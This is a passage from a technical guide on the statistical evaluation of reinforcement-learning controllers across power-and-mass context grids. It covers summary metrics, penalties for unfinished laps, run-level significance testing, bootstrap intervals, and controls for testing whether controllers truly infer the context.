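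If the correlation is high and the regret small in every run, the experimenter can reasonably choose by inside scores in later runs of the same method on the same task. Otherwise, it is better to choose by the scores in the outer band, which are already available for these runs. Even a high correlation in the band is only weak evidence that inside scores predict performance for a car with 150% power and 50% mass. Comparing the inner and outer halves of the band would show whether the correlation weakens with distance from the training range, without using any of the final test cells.

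## How should hundreds of test scores be summarised, and which differences exceed noise?

A sweep of 441 power and mass settings, with three runs per method and one lap per setting, produces 1,323 results for each method. These are usually summarised in two or three numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine which method looks best. The numbers should also show whether a difference between methods would probably remain if the controllers were retrained.

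### What each summary rewards

Two invented controllers, P and Q, are each tested in 100 cells outside the training box, 60 near it and 40 far from it. The scores are lap-time ratios, so lower is better, and an unfinished lap counts as 2.0. P scores 0.97 everywhere except in five far cells, where it crashes. Q always finishes, with a ratio of 1.00 in the near cells and 1.05 in the far ones.

| Summary | P | Q |
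|---|---|---|
| Mean over all cells | 1.022 | 1.020 |
| Completion rate | 95% | 100% |
| Worst cell | 2.000 | 1.050 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 1.485 | 1.050 |
| Mean over near cells | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| Mean over far cells | 1.099 | 1.050 |
| Interquartile mean (middle half of the scores) | 0.970 | 1.015 |

The plain mean puts the two almost level. It gives every cell the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the controller will meet every combination equally often. A designer who knows better can use a weighted mean,

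$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_c w_c\, G(\pi, c), \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1,$$

where $G$ is now the lap-time ratio. If 90% of the driving will happen in near cells, P wins by 0.983 to 1.005. If only 30% will, Q wins by 1.035 to 1.060.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that an algorithm can rank first merely because the weights given to the environments favour it. They recount that weighting all Atari games equally led to misleading claims of superhuman play. One alternative is to calculate the weights by solving a game against an adversary, so that no algorithm can come first through the weighting alone. These weights depend on the scores themselves, which adds uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, with 100 runs per algorithm and environment, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide with adversarial weights and 0.150 with equal ones.

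The worst cell matters most when a single failure would do serious harm. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) runs 30 episodes at each parameter value and reports the lowest and the mean of the resulting averages. But one hard setting can determine a worst-case score. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the pole-balancing task was often the worst one for a standard algorithm, so small improvements on other tasks would not have changed its worst-case score. On the racing grid, all five methods failed to finish at least one lap outside the training range, so each method's worst single lap scores 2.0.

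The lowest of many noisy averages is biased low, for the same reason that the best of many checkpoints looks too good. If 320 cells all have a true average return of 400 and each measurement has a standard error of 20, the lowest measurement will be about 342. The mean of the worst tenth, 32 cells, is less biased, at about 365. An experimenter can remove the bias by using half of each cell's episodes to find the worst cells and the other half to score them.

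Averaging scores by distance from the training range shows where a controller starts to fail. On the power-and-mass grid, distance can be how far power or mass lies outside its training range, whichever is larger. This divides the 320 outside cells into five rings, at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percentage points, with 48, 56, 64, 72 and 80 cells. A plain mean over all the outside cells gives the outermost ring a quarter of the total weight. Five ring means per method take little space and can sit beside separate means for cells with one parameter out of range and cells with both.

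The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the scores, so it leaves out P's crashes. It would also hide every failure in the racing study, because even the history-input controller left only about 16 of 960 laps unfinished. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly warns against leaving out bad runs. A standard algorithm occasionally produced controllers that always jumped off a cliff or flew away from the landing site, and excluding them would have hidden a real weakness. The interquartile mean better suits collections of games in which a few are trivial and a few nearly impossible. Medians also hide failures. When *ParamILS* (2014), a program that tunes other programs, was used to minimise the median running time, it chose settings that ran out of time on a large minority of problems.

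### Dividing by a reference driver

Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by the built-in driver's time so that slow cars don't dominate the average. The choice of reference can itself change the ranking, as in this invented case:

| Driver | Light car | Heavy car | Mean ratio to X | Mean ratio to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 100 s | 220 s | 1.050 | 0.907 |
| Controller B | 112 s | 200 s | 1.060 | 0.900 |
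| Reference X | 100 s | 200 s | | |
| Reference Y | 140 s | 200 s | | |

A beats B when X is the reference but loses when Y is. Y is slow in the light car, so dividing by Y's time shrinks A's advantage there. The geometric mean puts A about 1% ahead with either reference, because changing the reference multiplies both controllers' scores by the same factor. Jordan and colleagues combine the ratios to all the algorithms in the comparison rather than relying on one reference.

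Ratios don't work for returns that can be zero or negative. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* instead rescales each return using a lower and an upper bound for its task. This makes scores comparable across tasks, but the bounds are the same for all contexts of a task, so every controller still scores low in a hard context.

### What an unfinished lap costs

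Counting an unfinished lap as 2.0 determines how much reliability matters relative to speed. One unfinished lap raises the total by about as much as driving 100 laps 1% more slowly. Researchers who compare problem-solving programs similarly count a run that reaches its time limit as some multiple of that limit, and a contest for logic solvers has used twice the limit. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) calls the choice of multiple "essentially arbitrary" and recommends plotting how the ranking changes with it.

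The published completion rates outside the training box fit 8 unfinished laps out of 960 for RMA and 1 for SPARC. Grooten and colleagues don't publish the counts, so the calculations below are inferences from rounded percentages. Removing the unfinished laps from the averages gives

$$\text{RMA: } \frac{960 \times 1.0004 - 8 \times 2}{952} \approx 0.9920, \qquad \text{SPARC: } \frac{960 \times 0.9907 - 1 \times 2}{959} \approx 0.9896.$$

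SPARC's lead shrinks from 0.0097 to about 0.0024. Roughly three quarters of it came from a difference of seven unfinished laps. The same calculation for all five methods, with other penalties, gives these averages:

| Method | Unfinished laps | Finished laps only | Penalty 1.5 | Penalty 2.0 (published) | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 12 | 1.0006 | 1.0069 | 1.0131 | 1.1131 |
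| History input | 16 | 0.9968 | 1.0052 | 1.0135 | 1.1468 |
| RMA | 8 | 0.9920 | 0.9962 | 1.0004 | 1.0671 |
| SPARC | 1 | 0.9896 | 0.9902 | 0.9907 | 0.9990 |
| Oracle | 7 | 0.9888 | 0.9926 | 0.9962 | 1.0545 |

SPARC stays ahead of RMA in every column, so the penalty changes only the size of its lead. The oracle is slightly faster than SPARC on finished laps but falls behind once the penalty exceeds about 1.1. The history-input and observation-only controllers swap ranks at a penalty of about 1.9, just below the one in the study, so their published order means very little.

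Averaging only the finished laps is no fairer. Suppose one controller has a lap time of 0.98 in each of nine easy cars and 1.20 in a difficult one, while another has a lap time of 0.99 in the easy cars and crashes the difficult one. The second controller has the better average over finished laps, 0.99 against 1.002, although the first is faster in every easy car and also finishes in the difficult one. Grooten and colleagues call average lap time a biased metric and report the completion rate next to it. Comparing lap times only in cells where every run of both methods finished would be a further improvement.

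Trying several timeout penalties requires no new tests. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three programs that solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems, and their order is the same whether a timeout counts as one, two or ten times the time limit. The limit also needs stating because it affects the score. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) notes that raising the limit can lower a program's penalised average, since fewer runs then incur the penalty.

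A curve can avoid the penalty. For each ratio on the horizontal axis, it shows the share of all laps that the controller finished at or below that ratio. SPARC's curve would level off at 99.9% and RMA's at 99.2%, and differences in speed would be visible further left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends such curves, called performance profiles, because they show the whole spread of scores.

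### Three runs are three training outcomes

Each method's 960 laps outside the box come from only three trained controllers. A controller that brakes too late does so in many cells, and its results there are not separate pieces of evidence about the training method. The published standard errors for the completion rates make it possible to work out how the unfinished laps were divided among the runs:

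| Method | Unfinished laps in each run |
|---|---|
| Observation only | 0, 0, 12 |
| History input | 5, 5, 6 |
| RMA | 1, 3, 4 |
| SPARC | 0, 0, 1 |
| Oracle | 0, 1, 6 |

The observation-only controller's published completion rate is 98.75%, with a standard error of 1.25. Rates of 100%, 100% and 96.25% in its three runs give exactly these figures, and any other division of the 12 failed laps among the runs would give a smaller error. Two of its runs therefore finished every lap, as did two of SPARC's. A test that treated each method's 960 laps as independent would compare 12 failures with 1 and give a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal) of about 0.003. A test that compares the three completion rates of each method gives about 0.46.

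Training outcomes vary for many reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the random starting weights, the exploratory actions, the order in which the software replays stored experience and small irregularities in graphics processors, among others. At test time, starting positions add further variation. On a fixed grid of $K$ cells, with $R$ runs and $E$ laps per cell, the variance of a method's average is

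$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{lap}}^2}{R\,K\,E}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread of the runs' true averages over the grid, and $\sigma_{\text{lap}}$ is the spread of repeated laps by one controller in one cell. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 0.005, which is close to the value for RMA, and $\sigma_{\text{lap}}$ is assumed to be 0.03, three runs with one lap in each of 320 cells give a standard error of 0.0030. Ten laps per cell lower it only to 0.0029, while adding three runs instead lowers it to 0.0022. If the experimenter draws the test contexts at random instead of using a fixed grid, the draw adds another term, which more runs don't reduce.

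The right unit of evidence depends on the claim. A choice between two saved controllers can be based on repeated laps, since no further training will take place. A claim that one training method is better must be based on separate training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds. *VLA-Retain* (2026), a study of robot controllers, states that its intervals cover the choice of tasks for the tested checkpoints but not variation between training seeds.

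Three runs of the same method can differ on whether it helps. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, ran a majority-vote method three times and compared results on the same 175 problems. In one run, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11. It gained 19 and lost 29 in another run, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third. The study reports the range because three runs are too few to justify pooling them.

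### Testing SPARC's lead over RMA

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six statistical tests on simulated scores and on 192 real training runs of each of two algorithms. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. It divides the difference between the averages by the combined standard error:

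$$t = \frac{1.0004 - 0.9907}{\sqrt{0.0030^2 + 0.0011^2}} = \frac{0.0097}{0.0032} \approx 3.0.$$

How unusual this is depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how well the data determine the spread. With standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ and three runs each, they are

$$\nu = \frac{(e_1^2 + e_2^2)^2}{e_1^4/2 + e_2^4/2} \approx 2.5.$$

The resulting p-value is about 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −0.002 to 0.021. The data favour SPARC, but they don't meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The same test for SPARC's lead over each of the other methods gives:

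| Compared with SPARC | Difference | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0.0224 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| History input | 0.0228 | 13.4 | 0.0002 |
| RMA | 0.0097 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Oracle | 0.0055 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

SPARC leads the observation-only and history-input controllers by nearly the same amount, but only its lead over the history-input controller clearly exceeds noise. The history-input runs all scored about the same, whereas one observation-only run did much worse than the others. The very small p-value for the history-input comparison should still be treated with some caution, because three runs can by chance vary less than a larger sample would.

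With four comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by four, giving 0.0125. Only the comparison with history input is significant at that threshold.

A p-value of 0.07 is also poor evidence that two methods are equal. SPARC's lead over RMA is about 2.5 times the typical spread between runs. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test detected a true difference of twice the spread 37% of the time with three runs per method, 77% with five and 99% with ten.

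The number of runs needed per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the number of runs needed when success rates vary by five percentage points between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each version, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. For SPARC and RMA, detecting a true difference of 0.005 would take about ten runs each, if the published errors are a fair guide to the spread between runs. At six days per run, those 20 runs would take about 120 days of training.

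### Intervals from a handful of runs

The ± values in the SPARC study are standard errors. With three runs, an interval of one standard error either side of the mean contains the true average only about 58% of the time, which is why *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises against reporting standard errors. A 95% interval based on the t-distribution extends 4.303 standard errors either side of the mean for three runs and 2.262 for ten. The 95% intervals are 0.987 to 1.013 for RMA and 0.986 to 0.995 for SPARC.

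These intervals assume that the runs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In one example from the same guide, about 5% of runs turned out very badly. Ten runs would miss all the bad ones about 60% of the time. Three runs would miss them 86% of the time, making the method look far steadier than it is.

The bootstrap calculates an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The software draws a new sample from the existing runs, with repetition allowed, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated averages form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and combined the bootstrap with the interquartile mean. They found that published medians from a few runs were too unstable to show which algorithm was better. Detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile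 mean than with the median, and the bootstrap gave good intervals with as few as ten runs per game.

Their procedure resamples the runs separately for each game. That is correct for Atari, where each game has its own trained controllers, but wrong for a sweep, where the same controller is tested in every cell. Resampling separately in each of 320 cells would mix pieces of different runs and shrink the run-to-run part of the estimated error about 18-fold. The software must instead draw whole runs, keeping each run's cells together. *VLA-Retain* similarly keeps all variants of a robot task together in each draw. It also finds the worst category again in each draw, so the interval reflects uncertainty about which category is worst. If the contexts are a random sample, the software should resample both contexts and runs, as *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) does with participants and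 seeds.

Three runs are too few for a bootstrap interval, even when whole runs are drawn. All three draws are the lowest run 1 time in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The "95%" interval is therefore just the range from the lowest run to the highest, and for a symmetric distribution it contains the true average only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also found the intervals too narrow with three runs, and Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50. With so few runs, printing all three averages is more informative.

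In one example of current practice, the study of shared hypernetworks averages the returns of each of its ten runs over all contexts in a set, then reports interquartile means across runs with confidence intervals. Averaging over contexts first is better because a context where the controller fails still lowers the score, whereas an interquartile mean over individual contexts would remove such failures. However, the interquartile mean across runs can exclude a training run that fails completely.

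### Pairing the tests

Testing both controllers under the same conditions removes some of the noise. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tests every controller on the same 100 episodes and analyses the difference between controllers in each episode. For the car, both controllers would have the same starting positions and speeds in every cell, so a difficult start would affect both.

Pairing training runs helps only if the paired runs share some randomness. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate random seeds for the environment and the learner. If one seed controls both, networks of different sizes draw different quantities of random numbers at initialisation, so their environments then differ too. With separate seeds, the third run of SPARC and the third run of RMA could train on the same sequence of cars. Colas and colleagues treat runs as unpaired, which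 is the safer choice when runs share only a seed number.

Tests that use only the direction of each difference can't give a small p-value with very few pairs. If SPARC wins all three pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Five wins out of five give 0.06, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

### Reading the maps

On the published maps, a cell is black if at least one of the three runs failed there, so the map depends on the number of runs. If every controller has a 5% chance of failing in a cell, the cell is black 14% of the time with three runs ($1 - 0.95^3$) and 40% of the time with ten. The same method would therefore look less reliable in a study with more runs. Colouring cells by the share of unfinished laps solves this problem.

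A cell that isn't black is weak evidence by itself. Even if a controller failed on 63% of laps, three runs with one lap each would all finish about 5% of the time. Repeated laps therefore matter more for maps than for averages. Twenty laps per run would show whether a cell is dangerous for that run's controller, but only more runs would show how often training produces such a controller.

If two methods were equally good, each would be favoured in about half the cells of a difference map on average, and those cells would form patches because one weak run affects many neighbouring cells. The HalfCheetah map mostly favours SPARC over RMA, but Welch's test on the two averages outside the training range gives a p-value of about 0.25. The number of cells favouring SPARC adds little evidence, since the same five runs of each method produced the whole map. Separate maps for each run would show whether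 a patch recurs.

Testing each of 320 cells separately at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 16 significant differences by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00016 in each cell. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the cells reported as different, is less strict. But with three runs per method, a rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1 even before correction. It is better to name a few groups of cells before testing, such as one parameter out of range and both out of range, and correct only for the number of groups.

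### Reporting checklist

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) puts a falsifiable hypothesis first in its minimum requirements, followed by several independent runs. For a grid sweep, a report that others can check would contain the following:

1. The main claim, the main score and the groups of cells to compare, all fixed before the test, and whether the claim concerns saved controllers or training methods.
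2. The number of runs, cells and episodes per cell, including any runs that failed or that the experimenters left out.
3. The weight of each cell and the reason for it, with separate scores inside the training range, for one parameter out of range and for several.
4. The reference used for normalising, with the unnormalised scores in an appendix.
5. The completion rate, the time limit, the penalty for an unfinished episode, and the ranking under at least two other penalties.
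6. A score for the worst cells, taken from episodes that played no part in finding them.
7. Every run's average for each method, and a confidence interval for each main difference that treats whole runs as the unit.
8. The number of comparisons and the correction for them.
9. Maps showing the share of failures in each cell, with separate maps for each run in an appendix.
10. A file with one line per episode, giving the method, run, cell, starting conditions, score and whether the controller finished.

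## Does a good score across the grid show that the controller adapts?

A controller can score well in every cell of a grid in two ways. It may adapt, inferring the context from its inputs and driving a heavy car differently from a light one. Or it may have a single way of driving that happens to work in every car.

Good scores alone don't show that a controller adapts. Grooten and colleagues tested an observation-only controller, which receives no history. Even this controller finished nearly 99% of its laps outside the training range of power and mass, so its map of finished laps looks almost as complete as SPARC's.

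### The cost of a fixed behaviour

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training on widely different physics can make a controller cautious even on the standard robot. Similarly, a driver who always brakes early enough for the heaviest car is safe in every car but loses time in the light ones.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, measured this disadvantage on a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements. One controller trained without variation in wind and gravity, and the others trained with both at varying strengths. Some of these also had a network that inferred the conditions from recent experience. The table gives the average error in joint positions (lower is better) and includes the more accurate of two versions with inference.

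| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | 117.2 | 194.7 | 77.5 |
| Varied conditions, no inference | 132.7 | 151.6 | 18.9 |
| Varied conditions, with inference | 121.5 | 145.9 | 24.4 |

The controller that can't infer the conditions has the smallest increase, so it is the most even of the three by this measure, but the controller with inference is more accurate in both columns. Grigsby and colleagues explain that without inference, the controller averages its actions over all the conditions it trained in. Adding inference recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to this averaging in familiar conditions.

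### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

How much a fixed behaviour loses depends on how different the contexts are. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a controller that starts in the middle of a field and earns a reward for entering whichever of four circles the context specifies. If the circles are far apart, a controller that doesn't receive the context has to visit them in turn, while one that does can go straight to the right circle. If all four circles share an area, the controller without the context can go there every time and lose very little.

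The study that introduced the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, gives a formal definition. Let $\bar G(\pi, c)$ be the return of controller $\pi$ in context $c$, rescaled with a lower and an upper bound for the task, and let $\pi_c^*$ be the best controller for that context. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every context-blind controller $\pi$ has

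$$\max_{c}\left[\bar G(\pi_c^*, c) - \bar G(\pi, c)\right] \ge \varepsilon.$$

Every context-blind controller then falls at least $\varepsilon$ short of the best return in at least one context. Otherwise the contexts overlap, and a single context-blind controller can come as close as we like to the best return in every context.

Biedenkapp's toy problem is non-overlapping because it rewards only actions that differ from the context. A controller that cannot see the context and picks action 1 with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p$ in context 0 and $1-p$ in context 1, so it falls short of the optimal reward by at least one half in one of them.

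The definition accepts any positive $\varepsilon$, so the cars would count as non-overlapping even if the best fixed way of driving lost an unnoticeable 0.1% in the heaviest car. The size of the unavoidable loss is therefore more informative than the label. Nobody can check every possible controller, so the benchmark's designers assigned the labels by judgement, based on how well strong context-blind controllers did and whether the contexts required contradictory actions.

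### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

The benchmark's simplest hidden context is a switch $c$ that is either +1 or −1. The simulator multiplies every command by $c$, so at −1 a push to the left becomes a push to the right, as it would on a real machine with reversed wiring.

There is a limit on the average return a context-blind controller can earn across normal and reversed motors. With reversed motors, it moves the machine exactly as a mirror-image controller, which always gives the opposite command, would with normal motors. Its average over both settings is therefore the average of the two controllers' returns with normal motors. If those returns never add up to more than 80, because driving towards the goal earns 80 and driving away earns nothing, no context-blind controller can average more than 40. A controller with a history can exceed this limit, since one push is enough to reveal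 the motors' direction.

The main results cover fourteen environments with two context parameters each. Five reverse the motors and three swap two control channels, and these eight also change mass, pole length or limb length. Another five vary only continuous quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength, and count as overlapping. In the last, the controller must keep a number $x$ near zero while $x$ changes at the rate $c_1 a + c_2 a^2$, where $a$ is the action. If $c_2 = 0$, the action must be negative to lower $x$ when $c_1 = 1$, but positive when $c_1 = -1$. A nonzero $c_2$ can make a strong action move $x$ the wrong way. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 5$, an action of −0.1 lowers $x$ at a rate of 0.05, but an action of −0.5 raises it at a rate of 0.75.

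The study's own method is DMA\*-SH ("dynamics model-aligned, shared hypernetwork"). It works in three steps:

1. An encoder condenses a sample of recent states, actions and resulting changes into eight numbers.
2. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces weights for other networks, turns these eight numbers into the weights of a small module.
3. Three networks use copies of this module: the controller, the critic, and a model that predicts the next change in state.

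Only the prediction errors train the encoder and the hypernetwork. When the experimenters also trained the hypernetwork on the controller's reward signal, returns fell almost to zero.

The experimenters ran each method ten times with the three sets of twenty contexts described earlier. These are the rescaled scores outside the training range, where higher is better:

| Method | Inputs at test time | All | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
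|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | state | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Amago-2, a controller with memory | state, history | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Context as an extra input | state, context | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Decision Adapter | state, context | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| DMA\*-SH | state, history | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

DMA\*-SH scores 58.1% higher than domain randomisation overall, but the lead is 97.3% in non-overlapping environments and only 7.3% in overlapping ones. Its lead over the controller with context as an extra input is 11.5% overall, 14.1% in non-overlapping environments and 5.4% in overlapping ones.

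One task is to push a small mass towards a goal, with a maximum return of 100. When mass and friction vary, domain randomisation averages 61 outside the training range and DMA\*-SH averages 69. When mass and motor direction vary, they average 16 and 71. A good score across a grid of mass and friction would therefore be weak evidence of adaptation, while a good score across a grid of mass and motor direction would be strong evidence.

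Most of the lead over domain randomisation has little to do with extrapolation, because it is already 50.0% overall and 90.9% in non-overlapping environments on the training contexts. The motor switch has the same two values in all three sets, so the test outside the range checks whether a controller can recognise a familiar switch setting in an unfamiliar machine. On the training contexts of the reversible task, domain randomisation averaged 17, while DMA\*-SH averaged 78. Half of those contexts had reversed motors, so a controller that mastered the normal motors and always failed with the reversed ones would have averaged about 39, more than domain randomisation did.

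DMA\*-SH leads a controller that receives the true context as an extra input by 11.5%. The Decision Adapter, which Beukman and colleagues developed, also receives the true context but feeds it to a hypernetwork, and it comes within 4.6% of DMA\*-SH. More than half of the lead disappears when the network uses the context in a similar way, so the lead doesn't show that inferring the context is better than receiving it. Reversing a command means multiplying it by the context. A hypernetwork can represent that product exactly, whereas an ordinary network that receives both as inputs can only approximate it, because it builds its output from flat pieces. This doesn't guarantee better results on every task. When the controller had to swing a ball into a cup, the one with context as an extra input averaged 821 outside the training range, and DMA\*-SH averaged 719.

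An evaluator who uses such a method should also check what its history contains when a test starts. The published training procedure fills each context's history window with the results of random actions before learning begins. If a test did the same, the controller would have evidence about the context before its first scored step, which a strict zero-shot test doesn't allow.

### Predictive headroom

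Even when the context strongly affects the physics, a controller may have no need for a memory, because its current state already reveals the context. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much is left to infer. Their measure, predictive headroom, is the extra information that the context gives about the next state once the current state and action are known:

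$$I(c;\, s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s,a)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_c(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $T_c$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ in context $c$. The best prediction without the context is $\bar T$, a mixture of the $T_c$ weighted by how likely each context is given the state and action. The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next state that occurred. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much the average penalty increases when $\bar T$ is used instead of $T_c$.

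Suppose the wind always pushes an object one cell left or right, with equal probability. Without any clue to the direction, the headroom is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the object's position already makes one direction 90% likely, the headroom is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$. If the position fully determines the direction, the headroom is zero, even though the wind is just as strong.

The main experiment uses a small grid world with 36 open cells, where the agent can face four ways and has seven actions. At the start of each episode, the software draws a horizontal and a vertical wind, each with a strength between 0 and 1. After every action, each wind moves the agent one cell with a probability equal to its strength, unless a wall is in the way. Smirnov and colleagues collected 5,000 episodes of random actions and made three comparisons:

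| Comparison | States and actions | Weight of each wind | Wind | Failing actions | Hidden attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | fixed reference | as drawn | 0.871 | 0.062 | 1.006 |
| Matched | as visited | as drawn | 0.620 | 0.059 | 1.006 |
| Visited (the headroom) | as visited | as likely in that state | 0.077 | 0.055 | 0.109 |

The figure in the wind column falls by 29% from the fixed to the matched comparison, because the agent spends much of its time where different winds have similar effects. For instance, when the agent is against a left-hand wall, strong and weak winds from the right both leave it where it is. The remaining figure then falls by 88%, because the agent's position indicates which wind carried it there. A memory could supply only the remaining 9% or so of the original difference.

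In the second environment, every action has the same hidden chance of failing. The headroom is low there too, this time because the context makes little difference to the next state. In the third, a hidden attractor in one of four corners pulls on a moving point. The context makes a large difference, but the point's position and speed soon reveal which corner holds the attractor. Widening the range of parameters would not reliably raise the headroom in any of these cases.

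To test whether the state accumulates this evidence, Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals while the wind stayed the same. The headroom rose from 0.078 without resets to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps and 0.723 with one every two. In the attractor task, resetting both position and speed every ten steps raised it from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting only the position raised it to just 0.143, so the speed must contain much of the evidence. Resets also change which states the agent visits, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of lost evidence alone.

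The same thing could happen on a race track. If the observation includes the car's acceleration and the engine's current output, a controller without a history can still distinguish a heavy car from a light one and brake earlier in the heavy one. The observation-only controller's many finished laps might therefore come partly from adaptation.

These results are limited because all three environments are synthetic, the actions were random, and Smirnov and colleagues trained no controllers. A trained controller visits different states, so its headroom has to be measured on its own data. The measure also covers only the next step and only the actions taken. If the data contain no braking, differences in brake strength add no headroom, even if they would matter a lot at a bend. High headroom also doesn't prove that a controller needs the context. For example, mass may change how far each push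 moves an object without changing which push is best. In the benchmark study, the numbers that DMA\*-SH inferred contained less information about the exact context than those of simpler versions, yet it earned higher returns. The study's proposed explanation is that the method keeps the direction of the motors and discards much of the detail about mass.

### Why an oracle can do worse outside the training range

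An oracle does not always set the upper limit on performance. In the car-model experiment, it fell from first place to last on two of the three tracks, probably because the values of its context input were unfamiliar.

Beukman and colleagues isolated this effect on the pole-balancing task. They trained controllers with one small pole mass and tested them with poles up to 100 times as heavy. When they scaled the context so that the training value was 1, the test inputs went far above 1. The controller that took context as an extra input failed to generalise at all, and the Decision Adapter did worse than a context-blind controller. When they divided by the largest test mass instead, both controllers did much better. The poles and the training were the same, so the size of the inputs must have caused the failure.

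Smaller excesses in the context inputs did less harm. On a version of the task with $c_1$ and $c_2$, the Decision Adapter coped with inputs two or three times too large. This fits the racing results, where the highest power on the power-and-mass grid is only 1.2 times the highest in training, and the oracle still had the second-best average outside the range. A kart or a pickup truck, by contrast, can be unusual in several features at once.

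Some of those features may hardly affect the driving, and irrelevant inputs can also worsen an oracle's performance. Beukman and colleagues added context inputs that had no effect on the physics, setting them to 1 in training and 0 in the test. With 20 such inputs, the controller that received context as an extra input did much worse, while the Decision Adapter was almost unaffected.

The design of the network matters even without such tricks. The Decision Adapter and a controller with context as an extra input both received the true context everywhere on a 21 × 21 grid of $c_1$ and $c_2$ values from −10 to 10, with training values no larger than 5. The Decision Adapter averaged 159 out of 200, and the other controller averaged 109. An oracle's score therefore depends on how its network uses the context, and a better network might beat it.

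### Controls to add to the sweep

The first control is a context-blind controller with the same training range, learning algorithm and amount of training. If its map is as good as the tested controller's, either the grid doesn't require adaptation or the controller can infer the context from the current observation. In the racing study, speed inside the training range is better evidence than the share of finished laps. SPARC was about 1% faster there than the observation-only controller (Welch's test, p ≈ 0.06). The difference suggests that SPARC uses its history, but the history could also help with things other than power and mass.

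An oracle shows how much a controller could gain from knowing the context. On Hopper in unfamiliar winds, SPARC recovered about 17% of the oracle's lead over the observation-only controller. On HalfCheetah the share was 205%. SPARC beat the oracle there, so the oracle is not a valid upper limit. The comparison would be more useful with an oracle that also receives the history, and with a test in which the software caps the context input at the edge of the training range, so that a car with 150% power is reported as having 125%. If the oracle drives better with the capped value, the unfamiliar input was hurting its driving.

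Giving a controller a false context tests whether it uses the context. Beukman and colleagues added random errors to the context given to controllers that balance poles of different lengths. The errors did not affect the context-blind controller, but the others got worse as the errors grew, so they were using the context. The Decision Adapter kept its advantage until the typical error reached 3 metres, half the length of the longest pole in training (6 metres).

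For a controller that infers the context, the equivalent is a false history. Shuffling the real one is easy, but a shuffled history is unlike anything in training and might upset a controller for that reason alone. It is better to use a genuine history from another car, recorded at the same bend at a similar speed, and to compare it with one from another lap in the same car. These are invented results for a light car with a strong engine:

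| History given to the controller | Lap-time ratio |
|---|---|
| Its own | 0.98 |
| From another lap in the same car | 0.99 |
| From a heavy car with a weak engine | 1.06 |

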